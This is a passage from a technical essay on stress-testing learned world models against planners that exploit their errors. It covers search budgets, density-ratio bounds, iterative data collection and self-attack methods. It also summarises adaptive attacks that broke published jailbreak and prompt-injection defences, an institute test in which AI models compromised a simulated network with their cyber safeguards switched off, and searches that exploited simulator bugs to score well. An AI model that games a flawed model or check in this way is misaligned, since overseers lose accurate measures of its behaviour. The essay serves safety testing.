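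Another remedy is clipping, which keeps every action within the range that appears in the training data. On Wall, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On TwoRoom, it lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 77% to 70%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. There the planner combined in-range actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. A falsifier that tests actions one at a time, or checks only that each is within range, would miss such errors.

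### Mislabelled training data

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored position labels. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the actual change in position, and the planner exploited this error with actions that were too large.

Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised success from 39% to 82%. Further training on the original labels barely helped, so the improvement probably came from correcting the labels.

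The model's validation loss, which measures prediction error on data held back from training, had been normal because that data had the same wrong labels as the training data. Developers can catch such an error only by comparing the model's predictions with a reference that doesn't share it.

This error affected ordinary actions, so a falsifier that compared predicted positions with the simulator's could probably have found it in a few tests. A stronger search would not have helped a falsifier that used the stored labels as the true positions.

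### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also developed a repair that leaves the world model unchanged. They trained a small neural network to infer the actions between two consecutive states. A plan gets a penalty if its actions don't match the ones the network infers from the world model's predicted states. They call this the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

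The network can't recover all five actions in a block. An agent that goes right twice and then up three times can end in the same place as one that goes up first, so the states before and after the block show the total movement but not the order. On TwoRoom, a network that tried to predict the individual actions did no better than guessing their average, while one that predicted their sum was almost perfect. The check therefore compares only the sums.

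In each round, the planner ranks candidates by

predicted cost + β × (σ_c / σ_r) × r,

where r is the average squared mismatch between the planned sums and the recovered ones. The spreads of the predicted costs and of the mismatches among that round's candidates are σ_c and σ_r, and their ratio puts the two quantities on the same scale. The weight β is set in advance on separate problems. The penalty steers the planner away from an adversarial plan when that plan's extra mismatch outweighs its falsely low cost.

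With the check, final success rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. On Wall with JEPA-WM, it raised MPPI's success from 56% to 94%. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. For comparison, penalising plans on which five versions of the model disagreed brought success on Wall to only 61%.

The check did not significantly improve results on the six combinations that had lost few problems. With JEPA-WM on Push-T, the measured success rate fell from 67% to 52%, so developers should find out whether a planner needs the check before adding it.

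Longer searches still need to be tested after the repair. With 60 rounds instead of 30, success on Wall with the check dropped from 76% to 65%. One possible reason is that the planner now minimises the combined cost, so a longer search can also find bad plans with a low mismatch. Because a repaired planner searches differently, it needs a new test campaign, again with search budgets larger than its own.

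### Defences that failed against stronger attacks

Researchers ran into the same problem years earlier with image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) defines an adversarial example as an image with a small, carefully chosen change that makes the classifier name the wrong thing. In an example from Kohli and colleagues, a classifier identifies a picture of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change too small to see, the classifier is equally confident that the picture shows a race car.

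Many researchers proposed defences against adversarial examples, tested them against known attacks and reported that they worked. According to Kohli and colleagues, many classifiers that looked robust against weak attacks got essentially nothing right under stronger ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three studies that defeated such defences. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A later team broke seven of nine defences that one leading conference had accepted in 2018, and another broke all thirteen of the defences from 2018 to 2020 that it examined.

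The seven broken defences had relied on "obfuscated gradients", which stopped attacks that followed the gradient from finding adversarial examples but did not remove those examples. Attacks designed to get around the obfuscation found them. A falsifier that relies on gradients can fail in the same way on a world model, and it would then report no errors, just as it would if the model had none.

Some defences have held up. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples remain fairly robust to the kind of attack used in training, and a few methods come with a proof that no change below a certain size can fool the classifier. But that robustness does not extend to other kinds of attack, and the proofs usually cover only very small changes.

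The same thing has happened with language models. Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 defences meant to stop people from getting harmful output from a model or hijacking it with planted instructions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used much more computing power, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a fixed list of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

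In a competition with over 500 participants, people found successful attacks in every scenario, including ones where no attack on the fixed list had worked. Testers who only run an old search for longer may still miss what a person studying the target would notice. The competitors wanted the defence to fail, but a planner can exploit a model's errors without any such aim.

### A network that withstood one model and not the next

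The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a recent example from cybersecurity. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network so far. Its builders had tried to secure it and did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt to compromise it. Of the two later models, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

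If the institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, its results would not have shown any of the weaknesses that the later models found. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), had expected it to hold for much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login credentials. The runs therefore show what the models could do from a foothold inside the network, but not whether they could have broken in from outside. No security staff were watching the network, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

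The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts. Its failures therefore reflect the model and those settings as much as the network. Likewise, if developers use any AI system as a falsifier and it refuses some of the tests or stops after an hour, its failure to find errors partly reflects those limits.

### Raising the budget in steps

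A single search at a single budget can't show whether a little more effort would have found more errors. A tester can get some idea by increasing the budget in steps and recording what each step finds:

1. Write down the planner's deployed settings: candidates per round, number of rounds, plan length, computing power and access to the model's internals. Estimate how many plans it will make in total. If operators can raise any setting, use the highest value they can choose.
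2. Fix the reference, the tolerance and the range of situations in which the model is supposed to be accurate.
3. Try the falsifier on a model with a known error. The released DINO-WM model for Wall would do. A falsifier that can't find that error isn't ready to clear another model.
4. Start well below the planner's budget and multiply it by about three at each step, until the search is at least three times and preferably ten times as large as the planner's. Increase the candidates per round and the number of rounds separately.
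5. Repeat each step several times from different random starting points.
6. Confirm every counterexample on the reference, and group those with the same cause.
7. Plot the number of distinct errors against the budget, and mark the planner's own budget on the plot. On a second plot, show the largest disagreement found at each step.

Repeating the search matters because even a capable searcher often fails. On an earlier and easier network, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, three attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

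The institute also plotted how many of the attack's 32 steps each model completed as it used more computation. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model 16. A plot of partial progress can give a warning before any attempt fully succeeds. For a world model, the largest disagreement gives the same kind of warning. If it keeps growing towards the tolerance, a larger search may well find one that exceeds the tolerance.

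Step 6 guards against false finds, because a strong search will exploit mistakes in the test as well as in the model. For example, one team reported that it had broken an image defence almost completely. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that the attack had changed images by up to about ten times the permitted amount, and that the defence kept meaningful robustness within the limit. A mispredicted skid on ice is also a false find if the world model is meant only for dry roads, but someone then has to make sure that the planner never uses the model on ice.

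If the curve is still rising at the planner's budget, the planner will probably find errors that the campaign has not. Developers can correct the known errors and retrain the model, but the retrained model may have new errors, so the search has to start over.

A flat curve is more reassuring if each step adds enough plans. Suppose a random search has tried 1,000,000 plans and missed an error that covers one plan in a million. Adding another 200,000 plans would leave the curve flat 82% of the time despite the error, while tripling the total to 3,000,000 would leave it flat only 14% of the time.

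Flatness is harder to interpret for a guided search, because a search that has settled in one region can run ten times longer without trying anything substantially different. New starting points help, and so does a falsifier that uses a different method.

If the curve stays flat well past the planner's budget, more of the same search has stopped finding errors over the range tested. Predicting what would happen at a budget a hundred times larger requires statistical extrapolation and further assumptions. The curve also doesn't cover plans that the planner produces often but the falsifier rarely produces, a mismatch that density ratios measure. If a search finds nothing at any budget, its curve is flat from the start, as GPT-5.6 Sol's would have been on Zero Energy.

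## Matching the actions the planner will take

A falsifier can search harder than the planner and still rarely test the actions the planner will take. Suppose a delivery robot's falsifier tries a million plans, but only 0.1% of them use the ramp to the loading bay, while the deployed planner uses the ramp in 20% of its plans. The density ratio measures this mismatch by dividing how often the planner produces a course of action by how often the falsifier did, which gives 200 for the ramp.

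### A bound on the planner's chance of meeting an error

Let p(x) be the probability that the planner's next plan is x, where x includes the situation as well as the actions. Let q(x) be the probability that the falsifier's next test is x, and let C be the largest value of p(x)/q(x). E is the set of plans on which the world model is wrong. Because p(x) ≤ C × q(x) for every x, adding up over E gives

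P(E) = Σ p(x) ≤ C × Σ q(x) = C × Q(E).

The planner's chance of encountering an error is therefore at most C times the falsifier's. If the falsifier encounters an error once in 10,000 tests and C is 20, the planner encounters one at most once in 500 plans. The proof holds for any kind of error, wherever it occurs.

If the planner ever chooses a plan that the falsifier never tries, q(x) is zero for that plan and C is infinite. No finite bound is then possible, because all the errors might lie among the untried plans, and the falsifier could run forever without finding one.

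Small differences at each step also compound. Suppose the falsifier goes left or right with equal probability at every step, while the planner goes left 60% of the time. The ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for a single left turn, but 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, for a plan of 50 left turns. If the falsifier hits an error once in 10,000 tests, the bound on the planner's chance of hitting it is 91%, too high to be useful.

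A tester who compares actions one at a time would see only the 1.2 and would miss bad combinations of actions, like those that remained after clipping in Tian and colleagues' Cube task.

### Tighter measures

The bound is so loose because C depends on the most extreme plan, however rarely the planner produces it. In the example, the planner goes left 50 times in a row about once in 120 billion plans. A typical plan has 30 left turns and 20 right turns, and its ratio is only 2.7.

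One way to tighten the bound is to choose a cap K and treat the plans above it separately:

P(E) ≤ K × Q(E) + (the share of the planner's plans with a ratio above K).

The formula applies the original bound to plans with a ratio up to K and counts every other plan as hitting an error. With K = 100, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.6%, so the upper bound on the planner's chance of hitting an error falls from 91% to 1.6%. This version also works when C is infinite. If 2% of the planner's plans leave the tested range, they add two percentage points to the bound.

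Another bound uses A, the average ratio over the planner's own plans. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, P(E) is at most √(A × Q(E)). Here A is 1.04⁵⁰, or about 7.1, so the bound is 2.7%. Neither bound is far from the true worst case. If the errors lay in the worst possible places, the planner would meet one in about 1% of its plans.

Testers rarely have formulas for p and q, but they can estimate the ratio by training a classifier on equal numbers of plans from the planner and the falsifier. If the classifier gives a plan a 90% chance of being the planner's, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The estimates are least reliable where the falsifier has few plans, which is also where the ratio is largest. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to test more, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that the testing was sufficient.

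### Errors outside the demonstrated actions

Developers often check a robot's world model on demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these checks miss. It tests six world models trained on demonstrations, comparing their predicted videos with a simulator's outcomes for 1,750 action sequences across 50 tasks.

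Some sequences came straight from demonstrations. For the rest, the team replayed demonstrated actions from a different starting state, changed them slightly, took actions from a learned policy, or sampled from the whole range of feasible actions. Their error score combines the robot hand's distance from its true path with a fixed penalty for broken images.

All six models did worse outside the demonstrations, by 0.022 to 0.048 metres on this score. Their overall scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.10. Some of the wrong videos looked plausible but showed the robot making a different movement from the one commanded, so a person who only watched the videos could have judged them correct.

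Training on a wider range of actions reduced the errors but did not remove them. The overall score fell from 0.071 to 0.037 for one model, Motus, and from 0.031 to 0.024 for another, DreamDojo.

### Testing the planner's own plans

The simplest way to match the planner is to include its own plans in the tests. If they make up half the tests, then q(x) is at least half of p(x) for every plan x, so C is at most 2, no matter how long or unusual the plans are.

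The planner uses the model to choose its plans, so when developers correct the model using test results, the planner chooses different plans and the old tests no longer match them. Control engineers have long dealt with this by alternating between collecting data and redesigning the controller. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee. "Agnostic" means that none of the candidate models has to be exactly right.

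They first worked out what can go wrong when developers collect data only once. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π in reality, so that lower is better. Let π̂ be the policy that is best according to the fitted model, and π′ any other policy. C(π) is the largest ratio between how often π takes an action in a state and how often the data include that action in that state. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ½[C(π̂) + C(π′)] × G × e.

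Here e is the model's average error on the data, measured as twice the share of probability that the model misplaces. The factor G = γR/(1 − γ)² converts prediction errors into errors in total cost, where R is the range of single-step costs and γ is the discount factor.

If γ is 0.9 and costs range from 0 to 1, G is 90. Suppose e is 0.001 and the data cover a good policy π′ well, with C(π′) = 2. If C(π̂) is 100, the planner's policy could have a total cost 4.6 higher than that of π′, where the worst possible total is 10. Ross and Bagnell show that some cases reach the bound exactly.

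C(π̂) is also likely to be large, because model exploitation leads the planner to places where the model underestimates costs because it has little data. π̂ is unknown during data collection, so the safest single round of exploration is often to try every state–action pair the same number of times. C can then be as large as the number of pairs.

### Ross and Bagnell's loop

The algorithm repeats the data collection:

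1. Choose a source of exploration, such as expert demonstrations with some random variation, and start with an initial model.
2. Let the planner find the best policy under the current model.
3. Record true outcomes in the real system. Take half of the samples from the exploration source and half from running the planner's policy.
4. Add the new outcomes to all the earlier ones and refit the model.
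5. Return to step 2. After the last round, deploy the policy with the lowest real cost, or pick one of the policies at random at the start of each run.

Testers can run a falsification campaign in step 3 by checking the current model's predictions against the new outcomes before refitting. Half of those outcomes come from plans the planner chose.

If the planner solves each planning problem perfectly, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

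J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + C(π′) × G × (e* + r).

The term e* is the lowest error that any single candidate model achieves on the data from all the rounds. The regret, r, is how much worse the sequence of fitted models did than that best model. The bound no longer includes C(π̂), because half of each round's data came from the planner. With the numbers above and zero regret, the extra cost is at most 0.18 instead of 4.6.

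The guarantee has several conditions:

- **Some candidate model must fit all the data well.** If none does, the loop may fail, but the developers will see the error on the combined data stay high and know that they need a better kind of model. With a single round of data, the model can fit well and the planner can still fail.
- **The exploration must cover what good policies do.** Otherwise C(π′) is large for every policy worth comparing with.
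- **The planner must find nearly the best policy under each model, at least on average.** Any shortfall adds to the bound.
- **The regret must shrink as the rounds go on.** Methods with this property exist for many simple models, including linear ones. Developers of large neural world models usually have no such proof.
- **The developers must deploy the best policy or the random mixture.** The last policy has a comparable guarantee only if the planner's behaviour settles down from round to round, which may not happen.

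Even when all of them hold, the guarantee concerns average cost. An error that the planner encounters once in 10,000 runs barely changes the average, but it might injure someone. Testers still need to test the final planner enough times to find such rare harms.

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In the hovering tests, the loop produced good control with all three sources of exploration data, while a single large batch did so with only one. The loop also eventually outperformed the expert controller that had supplied some of the exploration data.

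An older method used the expert only in the first round and then relied on the planner's own data. It improved at first and then stalled, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to a lack of exploration. If exploration data make up only a small part of the total, a refitted model can fit the planner's current actions well and the exploration data poorly, and the planner may never find other actions that work better.

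### Results with learned world models

Robotics researchers now use similar loops with large video models. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a shift from training a robot's policy inside a fixed world model to improving the model and policy together. The model need not be updated often. *WoVR* (2026) trains a policy inside the model, records a limited number of runs with the improved policy, and then refines the model on them.

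In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how training on a policy's own runs changes a world model's mistakes. They replayed 50 short recordings of a real robot handling objects, 20 of them failures. A model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures. After further training on the policy's own runs, it did so in only one. It also missed four of the 30 real successes, up from two, but missing a success is the safer kind of error.

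The loop needed only two rounds, each with 50 real runs per task type. The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, and Guo and colleagues credit 11.6 of those points to practice inside the model.

*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that was updated repeatedly with one that was frozen. In a ball-tossing task, the robot's success rate rose from 25.56% to 26.67% after training with the frozen model, and to 40% with the updated one. When the robot had to pull blocks from a tower, the rates after training were 64.67% with the frozen model and 69.33% with the updated one. The difference is seven successes in 150 trials, which could easily be chance.

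In a third task, sliding stones towards a target, the updated model had an image error of 12.96 on the policy's own attempts, compared with 19.52 for the frozen model. But the updated model had trained on those attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would predict the next policy's attempts.

The loop helped much less in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, where the planner improves a plan by following the model's gradient. The researchers repeatedly ran its plans in a simulator and retrained the model on the outcomes. Success rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze but stayed at 76% on Push-T and 80% on Wall. The gap between the predicted and true distances to the goal did not shrink either.

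According to the paper, wider data coverage was not enough because the model's predicted costs still changed too unevenly as the actions changed, leaving dips where a gradient planner gets stuck. If so, the planner did not meet the requirement in Ross and Bagnell's guarantee that it come close to the best plan under each model. Training on deliberately disturbed inputs worked better.

Developers who use a loop should therefore reserve the last round for testing. In that round, the planner makes plans with the final model, and the developers run those plans on the reference and compare the outcomes with the model's predictions, without refitting the model.

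### New goals and new planners

A campaign that matches the planner perfectly at deployment can stop matching it later, even if the model and planner stay the same. For example, a new customer of the delivery robot may move in at the top of a steeper ramp. Most plans to that address lie outside the tested range, so C for the new deliveries may be infinite even if the campaign covered all the old ones. Changing the importance of existing goals has a similar effect. If the operator rewards speed more heavily, the planner will choose faster turns and narrower gaps.

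An upgraded planner can choose different plans for the same goals. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* gives an example from PointMaze, where two planners used the same world model. With the cross-entropy method, the predicted and true distances to the goal fell together, with almost no gap between them. With the gradient planner, only the predicted distance fell, so the gap grew as planning went on.

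An operator might well switch from the cross-entropy planner to gradient planning, because gradient planning can take less than a tenth of the time. A test campaign that used only the cross-entropy planner would have given no warning. Faster hardware can also make a planner stronger without any change to the software, because a planner that searches until a time limit can complete more rounds on a faster processor.

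### Repaired models

Correcting one error in a world model can lead the planner to exploit another. Suppose the model underestimates the travel time on shortcut A by ten minutes and on shortcut B by eight, so that both look faster than the main road, although neither is. The planner always takes A, so tests of its plans never include B. Once the developers correct the prediction for A, the planner takes B every time.

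The exploration half of Ross and Bagnell's data helps because it may include B before the planner chooses it. Otherwise the developers find B only by running the repaired system and testing its new plans.

A repair can also damage predictions that used to be right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this update regression in *Towards Safe World Models*. Training on recent conditions may make a model forget older ones. They found studies that measured whether updated models could still do earlier tasks well, but little evidence on whether a system stays safe after repeated updates. For example, a robot may still complete its deliveries after an update but pass closer to people.

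### People who adapt

Sometimes the planner's actions stay the same but the world's response changes, as with the increasingly aggressive drivers in Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example. A self-driving car may pull out at a junction just as it did in testing, when approaching drivers slowed down. Now they keep going because they expect the car to yield.

A density ratio calculated from the car's actions alone would be 1 in this case, because the car acts as it did before. If the testers recorded the other driver's behaviour and include it in the situation, the change shows up as a higher ratio for aggressive drivers. Otherwise, the same recorded situation and action lead to a different outcome than before, and a prediction that passed its test is now wrong.

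Wang and colleagues distinguish shifts that the planner's own optimisation causes from changes in the environment. Testing more of the planner's plans against old records of human behaviour addresses only the first kind of shift. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. In their self-driving example, monitors check the world model's assumptions as the car drives and start a backup action if those assumptions are about to fail.

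### When to run a new campaign

Wang and colleagues tie each safety claim to a particular version of the model and of the deployed system. A campaign report should likewise record the planner's settings, the goals and the operating conditions, so that someone can tell when one has changed and decide, based on the change, how much testing to repeat.

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New goals, or new weights on old ones | The planner's plans under the new goals or weights |
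| A new planning method, a larger search, longer plans, or faster hardware under a time limit | The planner's plans for all goals, at the new search strength |
| Any retraining or correction of the world model | All earlier tests again, plus the plans that the planner now chooses |
| New equipment, wear or a new site | A sample of earlier tests with fresh outcomes, then a full campaign if they differ |
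| People behaving differently around the system | The planner's plans again, with new observations of people |

Repeating the earlier tests after a change to the model takes little work, because the recorded outcomes are still accurate and the developers only have to compare them with the new model's predictions. After a change in the world, the records may be out of date, and the developers have to run new trials.

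Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, so operators should also log the planner's plans and keep measuring what share fall outside the tested range. If that share was 1% during the campaign and has since risen to 5%, the capped bound on the planner's chance of meeting an error has risen by four percentage points. Before deployment, while they have no running service to protect, the operators should decide what share will trigger a new campaign.

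## Using the planner to attack its own world model

A falsifier should search at least as hard as the planner and try the actions that the planner will take. The planner does both without tuning. Some researchers therefore propose running the planner before deployment, in a setting where failures harm nobody, and using its plans to test the world model.

The main advantage of this method is that testers check only the planner's final plans against the reference. The planner compares thousands or millions of candidates inside the model, which takes only computing time. Suppose again that the model overrates 1 plan in 100,000 by enough to outscore all the others. A planner that samples 100,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding such a plan and choosing it. Testers who check the plans from five separate searches have a 99% chance of seeing the error, compared with about 1 chance in 20,000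 if they check five randomly chosen plans.

### Bugs that simulated evolution found

People who evolve virtual creatures have seen this effect for decades. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the candidates that score best in a simulation and varies them to make new ones, much as the cross-entropy method samples around its elites. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of such experiments, and in several of them evolution exploited mistakes in the simulated physics.

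Karl Sims, for example, evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that calculated movement in small time steps. The approximation worked for ordinary motion, but its errors accumulated when something moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

In another experiment, the simulator saved computation by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, which sank slightly into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them back up, and the repeated pushes moved them along.

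In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, but they braked with a force too large for the computer to store. The simulator sometimes recorded this force as zero, so software that would have been disastrous on a real ship looked gentle.

Fixing one error sometimes left another for the search to exploit. A group of physicists had a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms and wanted to find low-energy arrangements. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but they ended the collaboration after the next search found low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law.

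Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so a tester can't use the collection to estimate how often a search finds such mistakes. The researchers also noticed many of the mistakes because the results were absurd. A creature that swam 5% too fast might have gone unnoticed, and only a comparison with real water would have revealed the error.

### Dalrymple's proposal of 2022

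*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early plan for safe AI that Dalrymple published under the online name davidad, includes a similar search. It describes AI services that help people write a formal world model. Some of these services would look for trajectories, or courses of events, that the model accepts but that people find very surprising. People would then have to decide whether the model is wrong or the world is stranger than they thought. Other services would look for trajectories that satisfy the stated goals but that people would strongly disapprove of, which tests the specification instead of the world model.

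The plan also has a verified simulator, which searches for ways a policy could go wrong. It divides the possibilities into groups and discards a group only after proving that the group contains nothing worse than the search has already found. AI can speed up the search by suggesting where to look first, but its suggestions cannot make the answer wrong. The simulator protects against a bad policy but relies on the world model being right. Dalrymple has since added a note that the later *Safeguarded AI* thesis largely replaces the draft.

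Checking whether a prediction surprises people is useful where nobody can run an experiment, but it catches only errors that look strange. Most of the adversarial plans that Tian and colleagues studied had predicted endings that looked ordinary, so finding such errors requires a reference to compare the predictions against.

### Running the planner on its ordinary goals

The simplest form of self-attack leaves the planner's objective alone:

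1. Freeze the world model and give the planner its deployed settings or stronger ones.
2. Draw starting situations and goals from those expected in use, and add some unusual ones.
3. Let the planner make a plan for each. Save the plan and every state that the model predicts along the way.
4. Carry out each plan on the reference from start to finish, without replanning. If outcomes vary by chance, repeat the plan.
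5. Compare the predicted and true states step by step. The first step where they differ by more than the tolerance is the best place to look for the cause.
6. Record how much worse the true result was than the predicted one.

For step 6, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* subtracts the predicted final distance to the goal from the true one. A large positive difference means the plan ended much farther from the goal than the model predicted, and a negative one means it ended closer. Testers can also execute the planner's intermediate plans, as Tian and colleagues did after every round.

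Running the planner on ordinary goals exposes the errors it would exploit in use, the common ones first. If the test goals match the real ones, the density ratio is 1.

Tests that use the planner to attack its own world model rarely find errors that make an action look worse than it is. If the model wrongly predicts that a bridge will collapse, the planner avoids the bridge, so these tests don't reveal the mistake. The detour usually just takes longer, but it can also be more dangerous than the bridge.

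Runs with ordinary goals also miss errors that matter only for rare goals. If one goal in 1,000 leads the planner to an error, testing 300 goals has a 74% chance of missing it. Thorough search inside the model doesn't help if the testers never set a goal that leads to the error.

### Rewarding a program for finding errors

Testers can find a wider range of errors by having the planner search for the largest gap between the model's prediction and the true outcome, rather than pursue a useful goal. This search can find predictions that are too pessimistic as well as those that are too optimistic.

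Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, do this in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build. Their world model predicts the video frames that follow from a player's actions, and the game itself serves as the reference. The search uses a trained policy instead of a planner that starts afresh each time:

1. Train the world model on recordings of people playing.
2. Start the error-seeking policy as a copy of a program that imitates human players. Keep another copy unchanged as a standard of normal play.
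3. Let the policy play the game. Give the world model the same opening frames and the same actions, and have it predict the rest.
4. Score the run by how wrong the prediction was.
5. Adjust the policy to make high-scoring runs more likely, with a penalty for straying from normal play.
6. Save the runs that expose large errors. Retrain the world model on an equal mix of saved runs and original recordings.
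7. Score the saved runs again with the retrained model and return to step 3.

A tester who only wants to find errors can repeat steps 3 to 5 and leave the model unchanged.

The score in step 4 is

z(frame error) + λ × z(motion error) + change in frame error.

The frame error is the distance between compressed versions of the predicted and true frames. The motion error compares how each point in the picture moves in the prediction and in the true frames, because a prediction can look right and still respond wrongly to the player's actions. The function z puts both errors on a common scale, and λ sets the weight of the motion error. The last term compares a saved run's current error with its error at the previous scoring, so runs that retraining has not improved keep their priority.

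In step 5, the policy maximises the score minus c × D. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's action probabilities differ from those of normal play, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

With c set to 0.5, the policy mostly learned to swing the camera around rapidly. The world model predicted these runs very poorly but learned little of use from them. With stronger penalties, the policies found 27 combinations of actions that appeared in neither the recordings nor normal play.

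The whirling camera is a real counterexample, and it matters to a tester if the deployed planner might move the camera that way. The penalty should therefore keep the search near the planner's own behaviour. A penalty based on a human standard could steer the search away from the planner's strangest plans, which most need testing.

The largest gap may also not be the most dangerous one. Testers concerned with safety can instead reward the planner for the harm a plan actually causes, counting only plans that the model predicts are safe. If the model permits a set of outcomes, the reward can be how far the true outcome falls outside that set.

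Changing the objective loses much of the efficiency advantage, because the search must use the reference to score every candidate. This was practical for Güzel and colleagues because a video game produces true outcomes quickly.

### Disagreement among several models

If reference runs are scarce or impossible, the search can look for disagreement among several models. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used this to make robots and game-playing programs explore. They trained five models to predict the next state, each with different starting values and a different random sample of the data. The program then earned a reward for actions on which the models disagreed:

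r(x, a) = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖².

Here fᵢ(x, a) is model i's prediction for action a in state x, and f̄ is the average of the five predictions. The models tend to agree where training data is plentiful, but each extrapolates differently where it is sparse.

The reward formula does not contain the true outcome, so a program can search for disagreement using only the models. It can also follow the gradient, because it can compute how the reward changes with each action. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses the same kind of reward to explore with a world model for driving.

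Using disagreement also avoids a problem with rewarding a program for prediction errors. Nobody can predict a coin toss, so the program could keep earning rewards by tossing a coin forever. With enough data, however, all five models predict the average of heads and tails, so they stop disagreeing.

The same property can hide an error from a tester. Suppose pedestrians at a certain corner turn left half the time and right half the time. All five models may predict that the next pedestrian will walk straight ahead, although nobody ever does.

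Güzel and colleagues prefer true errors for a related reason. They want to know where the model is wrong, and disagreement only shows where models are uncertain. A practical compromise is to use the models to search for plans they disagree about, then run only the most disputed ones on the reference to see which are counterexamples. Plans on which all the models agree still need separate tests.

### What retraining on the finds achieves

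Developers will want to repair the errors that an attack finds. Güzel and colleagues retrained a model on error-seeking runs and compared it with one that had the same amount of extra training on runs of normal play. On three kinds of task absent from the original recordings, the motion error fell from 28.16 to 24.60 after training on the error-seeking runs, and to 25.61 after training on normal play. Training on normal play therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that training on the error-seeking runs did.

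The attack helped more on unusual actions. For the 27 new combinations, the motion error was 9.1% lower than with training on normal play. On runs that error-seeking policies had found against other versions of the model, the frame error fell from 0.826 to 0.685, leaving 83% of the original error. Güzel and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

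*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* describes a cheaper method, adversarial world modelling, which needs no reference beyond the original recordings. For each recorded step, a program makes small changes to the action and to the model's internal description of the state, choosing the changes that increase the prediction error most. The model then trains to predict the recorded next state anyway:

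minimise over θ the average of max over δ ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖².

Here z, a and z′ are the recorded state, action and next state, and θ is the model's parameters. δ_z and δ_a are the changes to z and a, each limited to a fixed size. Finding the worst changes exactly would be slow, so the program approximates them with a single step along the gradient.

This made the gradient planner much more successful. The table gives success rates with replanning, using the world model DINO-WM.

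| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, retrained model | Cross-entropy planner, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Push-T | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | 76% | 66% |

The gap between predicted and true distances to the goal also shrank, which had not happened when the researchers retrained the model on the planner's own plans.

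But nobody has carried out the changed action, so a disturbed input doesn't show that the model is wrong. The method assumes that a small change to an action barely changes the result. That is reasonable in the middle of a room but wrong at the top of a staircase, where a few centimetres can determine whether a robot falls. A model trained this way could become smoother and less accurate there. The success rates measure how often the planner reached its goals, so a safety case would still need tests in places where small changes matter.

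### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has examined whether training against an adversary can make an AI system safe in the worst case. The adversary searches for inputs that would cause a catastrophe, and the developers train the system on the inputs it finds. *Relaxed Adversarial Training for Inner Alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) adopts Christiano's standard that the system should perform well on average and behave acceptably on every input.

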